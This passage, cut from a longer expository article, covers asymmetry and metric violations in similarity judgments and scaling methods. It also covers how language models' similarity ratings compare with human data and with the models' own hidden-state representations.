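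Aguilar and Medin found some support for the assumption about attention. They asked students to list the features that came to mind as they rated each pair. For similarity ratings, the students as a group listed more distinctive features for the subject (an average of 57 per pair) than for the referent (51). They apparently did think more about the subject, but their ratings didn't show the asymmetry that the contrast model predicts.

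Subtracting one direction from the other shows what the asymmetry depends on:

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a) = (\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B-A)-f(A-B)] = (\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B)-f(A)]$$

The last step assumes that an item's total salience is the sum of the salience of its features, so the shared features cancel. In the example, China has eight features and North Korea has four, so the asymmetry is 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4, the difference between 1.2 and −1.2. The asymmetry of any pair therefore depends on only one number for each item, its total salience. A spatial map can produce the same asymmetries if each point also has a number.

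### Maps with an extra number for each item

In 1978 the psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed getting this number from the map itself. In her distance-density model, two items seem further apart when the space around them is crowded:

$$\tilde d(x,y) = d(x,y) + a\,\delta(x) + b\,\delta(y)$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary distance, $\delta$ is the density of items around a point, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the density around the subject $x$ has the larger weight ($a > b$), an item in a crowded region seems further from an isolated item than the isolated item does from it. Suppose North Korea and China are 2 units apart, their densities are 1 and 4, and $a$ and $b$ are 0.3 and 0.1. The adjusted distance is 2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.7 from North Korea to China, but 2 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 3.3 from China to North Korea. The model gets the direction of the asymmetry right if prominent countries lie in crowded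 regions, which is plausible because they have something in common with many others.

The model adds only two weights to the whole map, so data can easily contradict it. But it is hard to apply to a language model. If each pair is presented in a new conversation, the other countries in the study can't affect the language model's answer. The neighbors that matter would be all the countries in its training data, and many of them may not be on the map.

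Robert Nosofsky, whose exemplar model predicted how people classify rocks, gave a more general reply in 1991. He used a formula that Eric Holman had published in 1979:

$$p(i,j) = F\big[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)\big]$$

In Nosofsky's account, the judged similarity of $i$ to $j$ is $F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)]$, where $F$ is any increasing function, $s(i,j)$ is a symmetric similarity that can come from distances on a map, $r(i)$ is a bias for the subject and $c(j)$ is a bias for the referent. If $F$ leaves its input unchanged and the subject biases are zero, a symmetric similarity of 6 with referent biases of +1 for China and −1 for North Korea gives a rating of 7 for North Korea's similarity to China and 5 for China's similarity to North Korea. Bowdle and Gentner list several possible sources of these biases, including how often people encounter an item, how typical it is and how crowded its surroundings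 are.

On this account, asymmetric ratings are compatible with a spatial representation. But ratings alone can't show whether the biases are part of how a judge represents the items or arise only when the judge answers.

Item biases can't fit every pattern of asymmetry. When $F$ leaves its input unchanged, the asymmetry between $i$ and $j$ is $b(j)-b(i)$, where $b$ is an item's referent bias minus its subject bias. With 14 items, 13 independent numbers must account for the asymmetries of 91 pairs. The asymmetries therefore have to add up. If A is 2 points more similar to B than B is to A, and B is 2 points more similar to C than C is to B, then A must be 4 points more similar to C than C is to A. If C is instead more similar to A than A is to C, no set of biases fits. The contrast model can't fit this case either, as long as saliences add up and the weights are the same for every pair.

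### Splitting the matrix

Researchers can separate the asymmetry from the rest of the data before choosing a theory. Let $p_{ij}$ be the rating of how similar $i$ is to $j$. Any table with ratings in both directions is the sum of a symmetric part $m$ and a skew-symmetric part $n$:

$$m_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}+p_{ji}}{2}, \qquad n_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}-p_{ji}}{2}$$

If A's similarity to B is rated 7 and B's similarity to A is rated 5, the symmetric part is 6 in both directions, and the skew-symmetric part is +1 in the first direction and −1 in the second. Adding the two parts gives back the original ratings. An MDS program can scale the symmetric part, while the researcher models the skew-symmetric part separately.

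Ratings from two imaginary judges show why the second part is worth keeping. Each column gives the rated similarity of the first item to the second.

| | A to B | B to A | B to C | C to B | A to C | C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The averages of the two directions are 6, 5 and 3 for both judges, so their maps are identical. Judge 1's skew-symmetric values are 1 for A to B, 1 for B to C and 2 for A to C. Biases of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C reproduce these values exactly, which is consistent with C being the most prominent item. Judge 2's asymmetries form a cycle that no ranking by prominence can produce: A is more like B than the reverse, B is more like C, and C is more like A.

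For larger tables, the statistician John Gower published a method in 1977 that draws the skew-symmetric part as a separate diagram. The size of the asymmetry between two items is shown by the area of the triangle they form with the diagram's origin, not by the distance between them. The direction of the asymmetry depends on whether the triangle is traced clockwise or counterclockwise. Items whose asymmetries come from simple biases lie on a straight line, while items in a circular pattern like Judge 2's surround the origin.

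Many researchers average the judgments from the two directions, which discards any asymmetry. This is reasonable if the asymmetries are only noise. They can check this by comparing the gap between the two directions with the variation among repeated answers in the same direction.

But averaging doesn't remove item biases from the map. In the Krumhansl example, the average of 2.7 and 3.3 is 3, while the underlying distance is 2. If China has a referent bias of +1 in Nosofsky's formula, averaging leaves +0.5 in every pair that includes China. China then looks somewhat more similar to all the other countries than it should, which tends to pull it toward the center of the map.

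Asking about each pair in only one direction is worse, because the ranking of the pairs then depends partly on which country is named first. If a researcher goes through the countries alphabetically, China is the referent in the comparison with Albania but the subject in the comparison with North Korea.

Some methods discard asymmetry before scaling begins. Tversky points out that people are more likely to answer "tiger" when they hear "leopard" than "leopard" when they hear "tiger". The free-association counts of Schiekiera and colleagues can contain such differences, but measuring similarity by the angle between two words' rows of counts removes them, because the angle is the same in both directions.

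### Eight language models and 96 tests

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. Much more capable models have since replaced all of them. The models rated similarity from 0 to 20. The researchers used three wordings and four temperatures, from 0.001 to 1.5, for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

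To count as humanlike, a combination had to meet two criteria. The ratings had to be significantly higher at the 5% level when the less prominent country came first, in a one-sided test across the 21 pairs. And when a single prompt asked about both directions, the two sets of ratings had to be identical or at least not significantly different. The text of the paper reports nine combinations that met both criteria, but its table lists only eight:

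| Model | Wording | Temperature | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | How similar are A and B? | 0.5 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B | Is A similar to B? | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3 8B | Is A similar to B? | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Mistral 7B | How similar are A and B? | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| Llama 2 13B | Degree to which A is similar to B | 1.5 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4 | Degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | 0.035 |
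| Llama 2 13B | Degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| Mistral 7B | How similar are A and B? | 1.5 | 0.046 |

If no model had any asymmetry, 96 tests at the 5% level would produce about five false positives on average. If the tests were independent, eight or more false positives would occur about 11% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the tests share models and wordings, and because the eight combinations also had to meet the second criterion. None of the eight results is strong by itself, since the usual correction for 96 tests requires a p-value below about 0.0005 and the smallest in the table is 0.017.

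The pattern of results is no more convincing. Three of the eight combinations used the wording "how similar are A and B?", which has no subject or referent, so the contrast model predicts no asymmetry there. Those results could come from the order of the names or from chance. GPT-4 met the criteria in only one of its 12 combinations, and it did not meet them with the same wording at the other three temperatures.

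The second criterion is also questionable. Uprety and colleagues assumed that most people would give the same rating in both directions if they saw both questions together. Aguilar and Medin found the opposite. Their subjects' ratings became asymmetric only when the subjects rated both directions in succession, and just three people in that condition gave the same ratings both ways. By that standard, a model that gives the same rating in both directions is less like people than one that gives different ratings.

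Uprety and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 show humanlike order effects in some settings but mostly show no significant asymmetry. The second conclusion has much better support. The lack of asymmetry may not be a difference between these models and people, because the effect has proved weak in later human studies.

There seem to be no published tests of this kind on newer models, but suitable data may already exist. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues collected models' similarity ratings for pairs of numbers in both orders. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people prefer "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". People also placed a number such as 103 closer to a fixed 100 than 100 to a fixed 103. The models' ratings could show whether round numbers also act as reference points for them.

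### Separating position from grammatical role

The question "How similar is North Korea to China?" names North Korea first and makes it the subject. Swapping the countries changes both word order and grammatical role, so the usual comparison can't separate their effects. A language model might give more weight to the subject, as Tversky thought people do, or it might respond to which name comes first.

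Inverting the wording distinguishes the two. The table shows the four questions a researcher would ask about each pair, with made-up ratings for two models.

| Question | Subject | Named first | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is North Korea to China? | North Korea | North Korea | 14 | 14 |
| To China, how similar is North Korea? | North Korea | China | 14 | 12 |
| How similar is China to North Korea? | China | China | 12 | 12 |
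| To North Korea, how similar is China? | China | North Korea | 12 | 14 |

With the ordinary questions alone, both models appear to have the same asymmetry, 14 against 12. The inverted questions show that Model 1 responds to grammatical role and Model 2 to position. To measure the effect of role, the researcher subtracts the average rating with China as the subject from the average with North Korea as the subject, which gives 2 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2. To measure the effect of position, the researcher subtracts the average for questions that name China first from the average for those that name North Korea first, which gives 0 for Model 1 and 2 for Model 2.

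The inverted wording is unusual, which might raise or lower ratings. If the effect is the same for both countries, it cancels when the averages are compared, because each average contains one ordinary and one inverted question. As a check, the researcher can list the two names before an ordinary question and vary their order in the list.

The researcher should decide in advance which country in each pair is more prominent, and run one main test per model on ratings averaged over several wordings. Otherwise, trying many combinations will again produce apparent successes by chance. The study also needs more than 21 pairs. Tversky and Gati got a t-value of 2.92 across their 21 pairs, and t grows with the square root of the number of pairs. An effect half as large, with the same variation between pairs, would need 84 pairs to reach that value. Asking the same 21 questions more often would reduce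 the noise in each rating, but not the real differences between pairs.

Half of the prompts should ask how different the countries are, because a model might give higher numbers in response to familiar phrases, and "North Korea is like China" is probably more common in ordinary text than the reverse. In that case, the familiar order would receive higher ratings for difference as well as for similarity. An asymmetry in the similarity judgments themselves should instead reverse when the prompt asks about difference, as it did for Tversky and Gati's students.

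If only position matters, averaging the ratings over both positions removes the effect, and the researcher can then use ordinary scaling. If grammatical role matters, the researcher should average over positions but keep the two roles separate, then split the resulting matrix into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. The symmetric part gives the map, and the skew-symmetric part shows whether a single bias for each country can explain the asymmetries.

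## Which other kinds of similarity does a spatial map misrepresent?

Besides symmetry, the metric axioms include minimality, which requires every item to be at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else. Judges can violate this axiom too. Tversky cites recognition experiments in which people mistook an object for a different one more often than they identified it correctly. Similarity studies seldom include identical pairs, so such violations rarely affect a map. Another axiom, the triangle inequality, applies to every three items in a study, and violations of it are harder to notice.

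### How a constant hides a broken triangle

Tversky adapted an example from the psychologist William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and in 1977 Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Suppose a judge rates the dissimilarity as 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 5 for Jamaica and Russia. No spatial map can reproduce these ratings, because the direct distance from Jamaica to Russia cannot be longer than the route through Cuba, which is only 2.

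Adding 3 to every number gives 4, 4 and 8, which three points on a line fit exactly. Adding a large enough constant always removes a violation of the triangle inequality, because the indirect path includes the constant twice and the direct path includes it once. The order of the pairs stays the same. Nonmetric scaling uses only this order, so it produces the same map for both sets of numbers, with Cuba halfway between the other two and zero stress. Tversky therefore wrote that rankings, or even ratings with an arbitrary zero point, cannot readily refute the triangle inequality, and he offered the example only as a reason to doubt it.

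With many items, the triangle with the largest violation determines the constant, which the program has to add to every pair's dissimilarity. If the constant is large, the repaired dissimilarities are all nearly equal, and such data need many dimensions. A violation that doesn't show in a map of three countries can therefore cause high stress when a researcher maps 50 countries on a plane.

### A test that a constant cannot pass

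*Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (Tversky and Gati, 1982) got around this problem with an extra assumption. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) describes it as segmental additivity. If $y$ lies on a straight line between $x$ and $z$, the distances from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$ add up to the distance from $x$ to $z$.

House plants were among the stimuli, and four imaginary plants show how such a test can work. Plant X has narrow leaves and a low pot, and plant Z has wide leaves and a tall pot. Plant M is halfway between them in both respects. Plant K, at the corner, has X's leaves and Z's pot. The triangle inequality says that the route from X to Z through K is at least as long as the direct path, and additivity says that the direct path is as long as the route through M. Together they require

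$$d(X,K)+d(K,Z)\;\ge\; d(X,M)+d(M,Z)$$

Each side of the rule has two terms, so adding a constant to every term changes both sides equally and can't repair a violation. If the judge finds K more similar than M to both X and Z, that ranking alone violates the rule.

Tversky and Gati predicted violations of this kind. Their coincidence hypothesis is that two objects that differ on two attributes seem more dissimilar than their differences on each attribute alone would suggest. K has the same leaves as X and the same pot as Z, and M matches neither plant on either attribute. The hypothesis applies to attributes that people can easily consider separately. They tested it with plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, and Scheirer and colleagues report that people's judgments showed statistically significant violations of the triangle inequality.

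Such a result shows only that the two assumptions can't both hold, so a theorist can keep the triangle inequality by giving up additivity. That option isn't available for an ordinary map, where distances along a straight line always add up. A scaling program will still fit the four plants perfectly on a plane, as Guttman's theorem guarantees, but it has to move M off the line between X and Z, so a reader of the map would not see that M is intermediate in both respects.

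In *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, Gati and Tversky found that 244 students judged two figures to be more similar when both were given a new attribute with the same value. A spatial map predicts no change, because a coordinate that two points share adds nothing to the distance between them. The contrast model predicts this increase because it counts shared features.

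### Analogies between pairs of words

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) looked for violations in judgments about relations. They tested an idea from 1973, when David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson used MDS positions of animal words to model analogies. If words are points, the relation between two words is an arrow from one to the other, and two pairs of words form a good analogy when their arrows are similar. For example, the arrow from "king" to "queen" should match the one from "man" to "woman". The idea became popular again in the 2010s with word2vec and GloVe, programs that assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the texts it appears in.

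To test symmetry, Chen and colleagues had people rate 500 comparisons between word pairs on a seven-point scale. Each person saw a given comparison in only one order, and each order received about 50 ratings. The order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. The average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pair shown first brings a particular relation to mind. Someone who starts with anger and smiling may see in both pairs a state that makes an activity unappealing. Someone who starts with exhaustion and running may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, a relation that doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger.

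The test of the triangle inequality used 12 sets of three word pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". The second pair makes a good analogy with the first, because both involve caring, and with the third, because both involve parenthood, but the first and third make a poor analogy with each other. The average ratings were 5.44 and 5.43 for the good analogies and 2.99 for the poor ones.

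Whether these averages violate the triangle inequality depends on where zero dissimilarity is set. If the top rating of 7 means zero dissimilarity, the dissimilarities are 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, which violate the inequality because the first two add up to only 3.13. Subtracting the ratings from 8 instead gives 2.56, 2.57 and 5.01, which satisfy it.

Scores computed from word2vec and GloVe did not differ significantly between the three kinds of analogy. Chen and colleagues conclude that better word vectors could not overcome the violations. This is right for symmetry, because the angle between two vectors is the same in either order. It is less clear for the triangles, because vectors can produce the human pattern of two good analogies and a poor one, even though those from word2vec and GloVe did not. For example, three vectors pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have similarities of 0.71, 0.71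 and 0 by the usual measure, the cosine of the angle between them.

They also gave each word the same numbers in every comparison. A current language model reads both word pairs before it answers, so it can judge one analogy by caring and the next by parenthood. Its ratings could therefore contain the same violations as people's, and a map drawn from those ratings would also hide them.

### Category names as nearest neighbors

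Suppose a study includes 20 fruits and the word "fruit", and a judge finds each fruit more similar to "fruit" than to any other fruit. "Fruit" is then the nearest neighbor of 20 items. On a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbor of at most five others, unless some distances are equal.

The reason is an observation that *Maximizing the Maximum Degree* (2024) credits to Eppstein, Paterson and Yao. If "fruit" is the nearest neighbor of both apple and pear, then apple and pear are further from each other than either is from "fruit". The side between them is the longest in the triangle, so the angle at "fruit" is more than 60 degrees. Only five such angles fit around a point, so "fruit" can be the nearest neighbor of at most five items in a plane. The limit is two on a line and 12 in three-dimensional space, so the 20 fruits need at least four dimensions. Nonmetric scaling can avoid the triangle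 inequality but not this limit, because the limit depends only on the order of the distances.

In *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces* (1986), Amos Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson turned this limit into a test for real data. They counted how many items have item $i$ as their nearest neighbor, $N_i$, and averaged the squares over all $n$ items:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i^2$$

This measure is called centrality. It equals 1 when the items form pairs of mutual nearest neighbors, and rises when a few items are the nearest neighbors of many others. For 21 items, some reference values are:

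| Case | Centrality |
|---|---|
| Each item's nearest neighbor picked at random (average) | 1.95 |
| Upper limit for any map on a plane | 4.8 |
| "Fruit" is the nearest neighbor of all 20 fruits | 19.1 |

Tversky and Hutchinson analyzed 100 sets of data. Most of the perceptual sets had a centrality low enough to be consistent with points scattered in a space, while many of the conceptual sets had a centrality that was too high. The worst mismatches came from sets that included the name of a category along with its members. Part of the difference therefore depends on which items researchers choose. Ekman's set had no item called "color", and a study of fruits can leave out "fruit".

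Category names are hard to avoid in large vocabularies, such as the 5,000 nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues used. A researcher can compute centrality from the ratings and again from the distances on the map. *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, by Tversky, Rinott and Newman, explores this use of the measure. If centrality is 19 in the ratings but 3 on the map, many items that the judge rated as most similar to one central item have other nearest neighbors on the map.

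Counting several neighbors of each item makes the result less dependent on single noisy ratings. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) counts how often each point is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of the others. In low-dimensional data these counts are usually distributed symmetrically around $k$, whereas a few points with very high counts, called hubs, skew the distribution. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) describes hubs as a normal property of high-dimensional spaces. A hub is therefore evidence against a map with two or three dimensions, but not against spatial representation in general.

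### Trees instead of maps

A tree can represent one item as the nearest neighbor of any number of others. In an additive tree, items are at the ends of branches, and the distance between two items is the length of the path along the branches. If each fruit has a branch of length 1 from a common center and the item "fruit" has one of length 0.1, every fruit is 1.1 from "fruit" and 2 from every other fruit.

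Hierarchical clustering uses a stricter kind of tree, called an ultrametric tree, in which the two larger distances among any three items are equal (Corter and Tversky, 1986, *Extended similarity trees*). If dog and cat are closer to each other than to car, both must be equally far from car. This rule suits a taxonomy but not the fruits, since apple and pear can't be 2 apart if each is 1.1 from "fruit".

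Distances in an additive tree follow a weaker rule about four items. There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances. In an additive tree, the two largest of these sums are equal. Four colors spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 break this rule. Neighbors are 1.41 apart and opposites are 2 apart, so the sums are 4, 2.83 and 2.83. An additive tree therefore can't represent a color circle.

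In 1982 Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll fitted trees and low-dimensional maps to 20 published data sets. Trees did better on 10 of the 11 conceptual sets, such as vegetables, and maps did clearly better on seven of the nine perceptual sets, such as polygons. Comparing a tree with a flat map is reasonably fair because both have the same number of adjustable values. For ten items, an additive tree has at most 17 branches and a flat map has 17 free coordinates. But the program also chooses how the branches connect, which gives the tree some extra flexibility. A researcher can compare the two models by how well they predict held-out judgments.

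A single tree still represents Cuba poorly, because Cuba belongs to one cluster with Jamaica and another with Russia. Corter and Tversky's extended trees handle such overlaps by marking features that items on distant branches share. Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989) list other alternatives, including overlapping clusters and networks. A network can link Cuba to both Jamaica and Russia without linking those two to each other.

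### Similar in what respect?

Cuba resembles Jamaica in location and Russia in politics, but the question "How similar are these countries?" doesn't specify whether to compare location or politics. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar is empty until someone specifies how they are similar. Any two things share countless properties, so "John is similar to Bill" tells a listener little until the speaker adds that both are avid chess players, which makes the word "similar" unnecessary.

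Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary. People usually combine many properties into one judgment, and how they combine them affects the result, whichever properties they use. The comparison also helps determine which properties they use. For example, someone comparing England with the United States may think of soccer because of England, then recall that the American team has played in the World Cup. Defenders of similarity can also point out that people's ratings agree fairly well and that MDS gives stable results. Critics reply that researchers and their subjects may simply share unstated assumptions about which properties matter.

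Medin and colleagues describe several ways in which context changes the judgment. A snake and a raccoon seem much more alike when people think of them as pets. Italy and Switzerland seem more similar when the study also includes American countries, because being European then distinguishes them from other items. In an experiment by Tversky, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and only the third option varied:

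| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people pay more attention to properties that divide the options into groups. People grouped the countries by political system when Poland was an option, which put Austria with Sweden, but by geography when Norway was an option instead, which put Austria with Hungary.

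Vote-splitting could explain much of this change, though. If everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, and Norway took votes only from Sweden, Hungary would get 51% and the two Nordic countries together 49% without any change in similarity. The actual figures were 60% and 40%, so vote-splitting would leave only nine percentage points unexplained. Choices from larger sets are therefore poor evidence of how similar a single pair is, unless the sets vary.

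Asking about difference instead of similarity can also change the result. Tversky and Gati gave 30 students 20 sets of two country pairs and asked which pair in each set was more similar. They asked another 30 students which pair was more different. If difference were just the reverse of similarity, the percentages of students choosing a given pair in the two groups would add up to 100%. For the better-known pairs, an average of 59.1% chose them as more similar and 54.4% chose them as more different, which adds up to 113.5%. For example, most students in the first group chose West and East Germany as more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, and most in the second group chose them as more different.

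The contrast model can explain this if shared features count for more in judgments of similarity than in judgments of difference. Suppose the two Germanys share six features and differ in six, while Ceylon and Nepal share two and differ in three. If shared features count double for similarity, the scores are 12 − 6 = 6 and 4 − 3 = 1. If they count half for difference, the scores are 6 − 3 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2. The Germanys score higher on both similarity and difference, which a map can't show because one pair can't be both closer together and further apart than another. Researchers routinely reverse similarity ratings to get dissimilarities, and this usually does little harm. In Tversky and Gati's ratings of 21 country pairs, similarity and difference correlated −0.98. But reversed ratings may not match direct ratings of difference, especially when some items are much better known than others.

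For a language model, a prompt that asks only "how similar" leaves the choice of respect to the model, and the model can choose differently for each pair. This is enough to create Tversky's triangle. Suppose the dissimilarities are:

| | Jamaica–Cuba | Cuba–Russia | Jamaica–Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Politics | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Whichever respect makes the pair more alike | 1 | 1 | 5 |

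Each of the first two rows fits an ordinary map. The last row, which an open question could produce, violates the triangle inequality.

An open question, which asks how similar two items are without naming a respect, is appropriate for finding out which respects a model uses by default. To interpret the answers, the researcher can add prompts that each name a respect and see which of the resulting maps best predicts the open ratings. INDSCAL can combine the maps if the respects correspond to shared dimensions. When the study concerns one property, the prompt should name it. For example, GPT-4o's open ratings of numbers partly reflected their digits, but it almost never made digit-based errors when the task clearly called for a quantity.

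The researcher also has to decide how much context to give the model. If the model rates each pair in a separate conversation, it has no common frame of reference for the comparisons. Listing every item at the start of each prompt provides one, but then adding or removing items may change the ratings of all the others, so two studies with different lists may produce different maps of the items they share.

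### Testing triplets before drawing a map

A researcher can check some of these assumptions before fitting any model. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) develops three indices for triplet tasks with a reference item. Their only assumption is that a judge who chooses $x$ over $y$ more than half the time finds $x$ closer to the reference, so they don't depend on how strongly a difference in distance affects the choice.

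The symmetry index looks for circles. Suppose a judge usually chooses B over C as more similar to A, C over A as more similar to B, and A over B as more similar to C. If distances are symmetric, AB is then shorter than AC, AC is shorter than BC, and BC is shorter than AB, which is impossible. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities, given the data, that the judge really has each of these three preferences. The index is the average over all sets of three items of

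$$\ln\big[1-p_1p_2p_3-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\big]$$

The two products are the probabilities of a circle in one direction or the other. If the judge makes each of the three choices that form a circle 8 times out of 10, each factor in one of the products is about 0.97, assuming all choice rates were equally likely beforehand, and the result is −2.4. If one of the three preferences is reversed, there is no circle and the result is −0.03. Without data, the result is $\ln\frac{3}{4}$, or −0.29, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. Values closer to zero than −0.29 favor symmetry.

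A good score doesn't rule out the kind of asymmetry Tversky found between North Korea and China. If a model chooses China too often because China is prominent, a symmetric table that puts China closer to every other country predicts the same choices. Only ratings in both directions can reveal that asymmetry. Triplets also can't reveal a violation of the triangle inequality. Victor and colleagues prove that any set of choices that fits a symmetric distance also fits one that obeys the inequality.

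The ultrametric index tests for a strict hierarchy. If such a hierarchy groups dog and cat together, apart from car, a judge asked which of the two animals is more like a car should choose each half the time. No finite number of answers can show that a probability is exactly one half, so the index measures how much better a hierarchy fits when a small share of the choices are assumed to be exact ties. The index is zero when there are no data, and a positive value is evidence for a hierarchy.

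The index for additive trees uses four items at a time. For example, red can be the reference for comparisons with yellow, green and blue. If red is furthest from green, and yellow and blue are the furthest apart of the other three, then no tree fits, because the sum of these two distances is larger than the sum for either other way of pairing the four colors. A color circle produces this pattern. Without data, the index is $\ln\frac{2}{3}$, or −0.41, and lower values count against a tree. Points on a line are a special case of a tree, so a result that rules out trees also rules out any one-dimensional arrangement. For colors, the index could therefore show, without a map or a stress value, that wavelength order alone can't explain a model's choices.

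These tests need many questions. Ekman's 14 colors form 1,092 combinations of a reference and two options, and the researcher has to ask about each one repeatedly. A model's probabilities can replace the repetitions if they are available. The researcher should present the two options in both orders, because the indices assume that position has no effect. Even a perfect score on every set of three items doesn't guarantee that one symmetric distance fits the whole data set, because a circle can also run through four or more items.

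## Does the map drawn from answers match the model's internal activations?

Researchers can check a map drawn from an open language model's answers against a second map made from its hidden states, using representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the similarity matrices behind the two maps. A psychologist who draws a map from a person's similarity ratings has no such internal map to check it against.

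### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera and colleagues compared behavioral and internal similarity matrices for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The behavioral matrices came from 17.5 million trials of forced choice and free association. For the internal matrices, they recorded the hidden state for each of the 5,000 nouns at every layer, and measured the similarity of two nouns by the cosine of the angle between their hidden states. They placed each noun in four kinds of context: 50 ordinary sentences, whose results they averaged, the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and the instructions for each of the two tasks.

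They also compared the hidden states with three other sources of similarities: FastText, BERT (a small Google model from 2018), and a consensus, which is the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models. The correlations below are averages over models, layers and contexts. The last two columns show how many of a noun's nearest neighbors among the hidden states are also its nearest neighbors in the other source.

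| Source of similarities | Correlation with hidden states | Shared among the nearest 5 | Shared among the nearest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% | under 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |

Forced-choice similarities correlate at 0.43 with the hidden-state similarities, so the two share about 18% of their variance. The consensus of other models' hidden states shares 55%, so it predicts a model's hidden states much better than the model's own answers do. On average, forced choice finds one of a noun's five nearest neighbors in the hidden states, or 20%. That is far above chance, which is 0.1% for five neighbors and 4% for 200.

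The correlations varied widely around the averages, from 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the nouns in the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with the nouns in ordinary sentences. Forced choice also gave a higher correlation for common nouns (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37).

Schiekiera and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers add information beyond the other sources. They fitted a regression to pairs of nouns from 80% of the vocabulary and used it to predict the hidden-state similarities of all 499,500 pairs among the remaining 1,000 nouns. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance on average.

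The reported gains from adding the answers aren't quite consistent. Forced choice reportedly adds 2.2 percentage points and free association 0.2, but the regression with all five sources explains 58.7%, only 1.8 points more than the baseline. This is possible because an extra source can make predictions for unseen words worse. But in a second version of the analysis the discrepancy is reversed, with forced choice adding 0.4 points, free association nothing, and the two together 1.0. In both versions, adding both sources gains two points or less on average, though the gain reached 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B with ordinary sentences.

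A correlation of 0.43 and a gain of two points are compatible if the answers mostly reflect what all the models have in common. If forced-choice similarities were related to a model's hidden states only through the consensus, a correlation of 0.58 with the consensus would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.43 with the hidden states, since 0.58 × 0.74 = 0.43. The answers therefore reveal much of the structure that models share, but little that is specific to one model's hidden states.

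Each model's answers are distinctive, however. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of eight models had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With free association it was right 58.7% of the time. A model's answering habits might explain this. All eight models saw the same candidate lists, so a model that tended to pick the first words on a list would leave a recognizable pattern in its similarities, whatever its hidden states were like.

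### What different models have in common

The strong consensus fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 claim that models converge on the same representations as they become more capable. Later studies disagree about what converges.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared the hidden states of 16 models for the same sentences. Across all sentence pairs, the rank correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5%. Two models may thus both place sentences about cooking far from sentences about law, but differ in which two recipes they place closest together. Some drop is expected because close pairs differ little in distance, so a small difference between models can reorder them.

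*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) seems to find the reverse. Similarity scores between networks depend partly on how wide and deep the networks are, and once the researchers corrected for this, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, though the networks still agreed about which items are neighbors. But Wu and Khosla measured how well a given pair of models agrees at each scale, while the earlier study tested whether agreement grows as models become more capable.

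*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead finds that representations in vision-language models converge on which items are related, both among near neighbors and across the whole set, but converge much less on the actual distances. If that holds for text models, two models' internal maps should agree better on which items belong together than on how far apart they are. This would also explain how half of a noun's five nearest neighbors can match the consensus when distances between neighboring sentences hardly correlate.

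Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that agreement among models could come from the human conditions under which all the training data arose. Such agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models have all found the structure of the world.

### Why there is no single internal map

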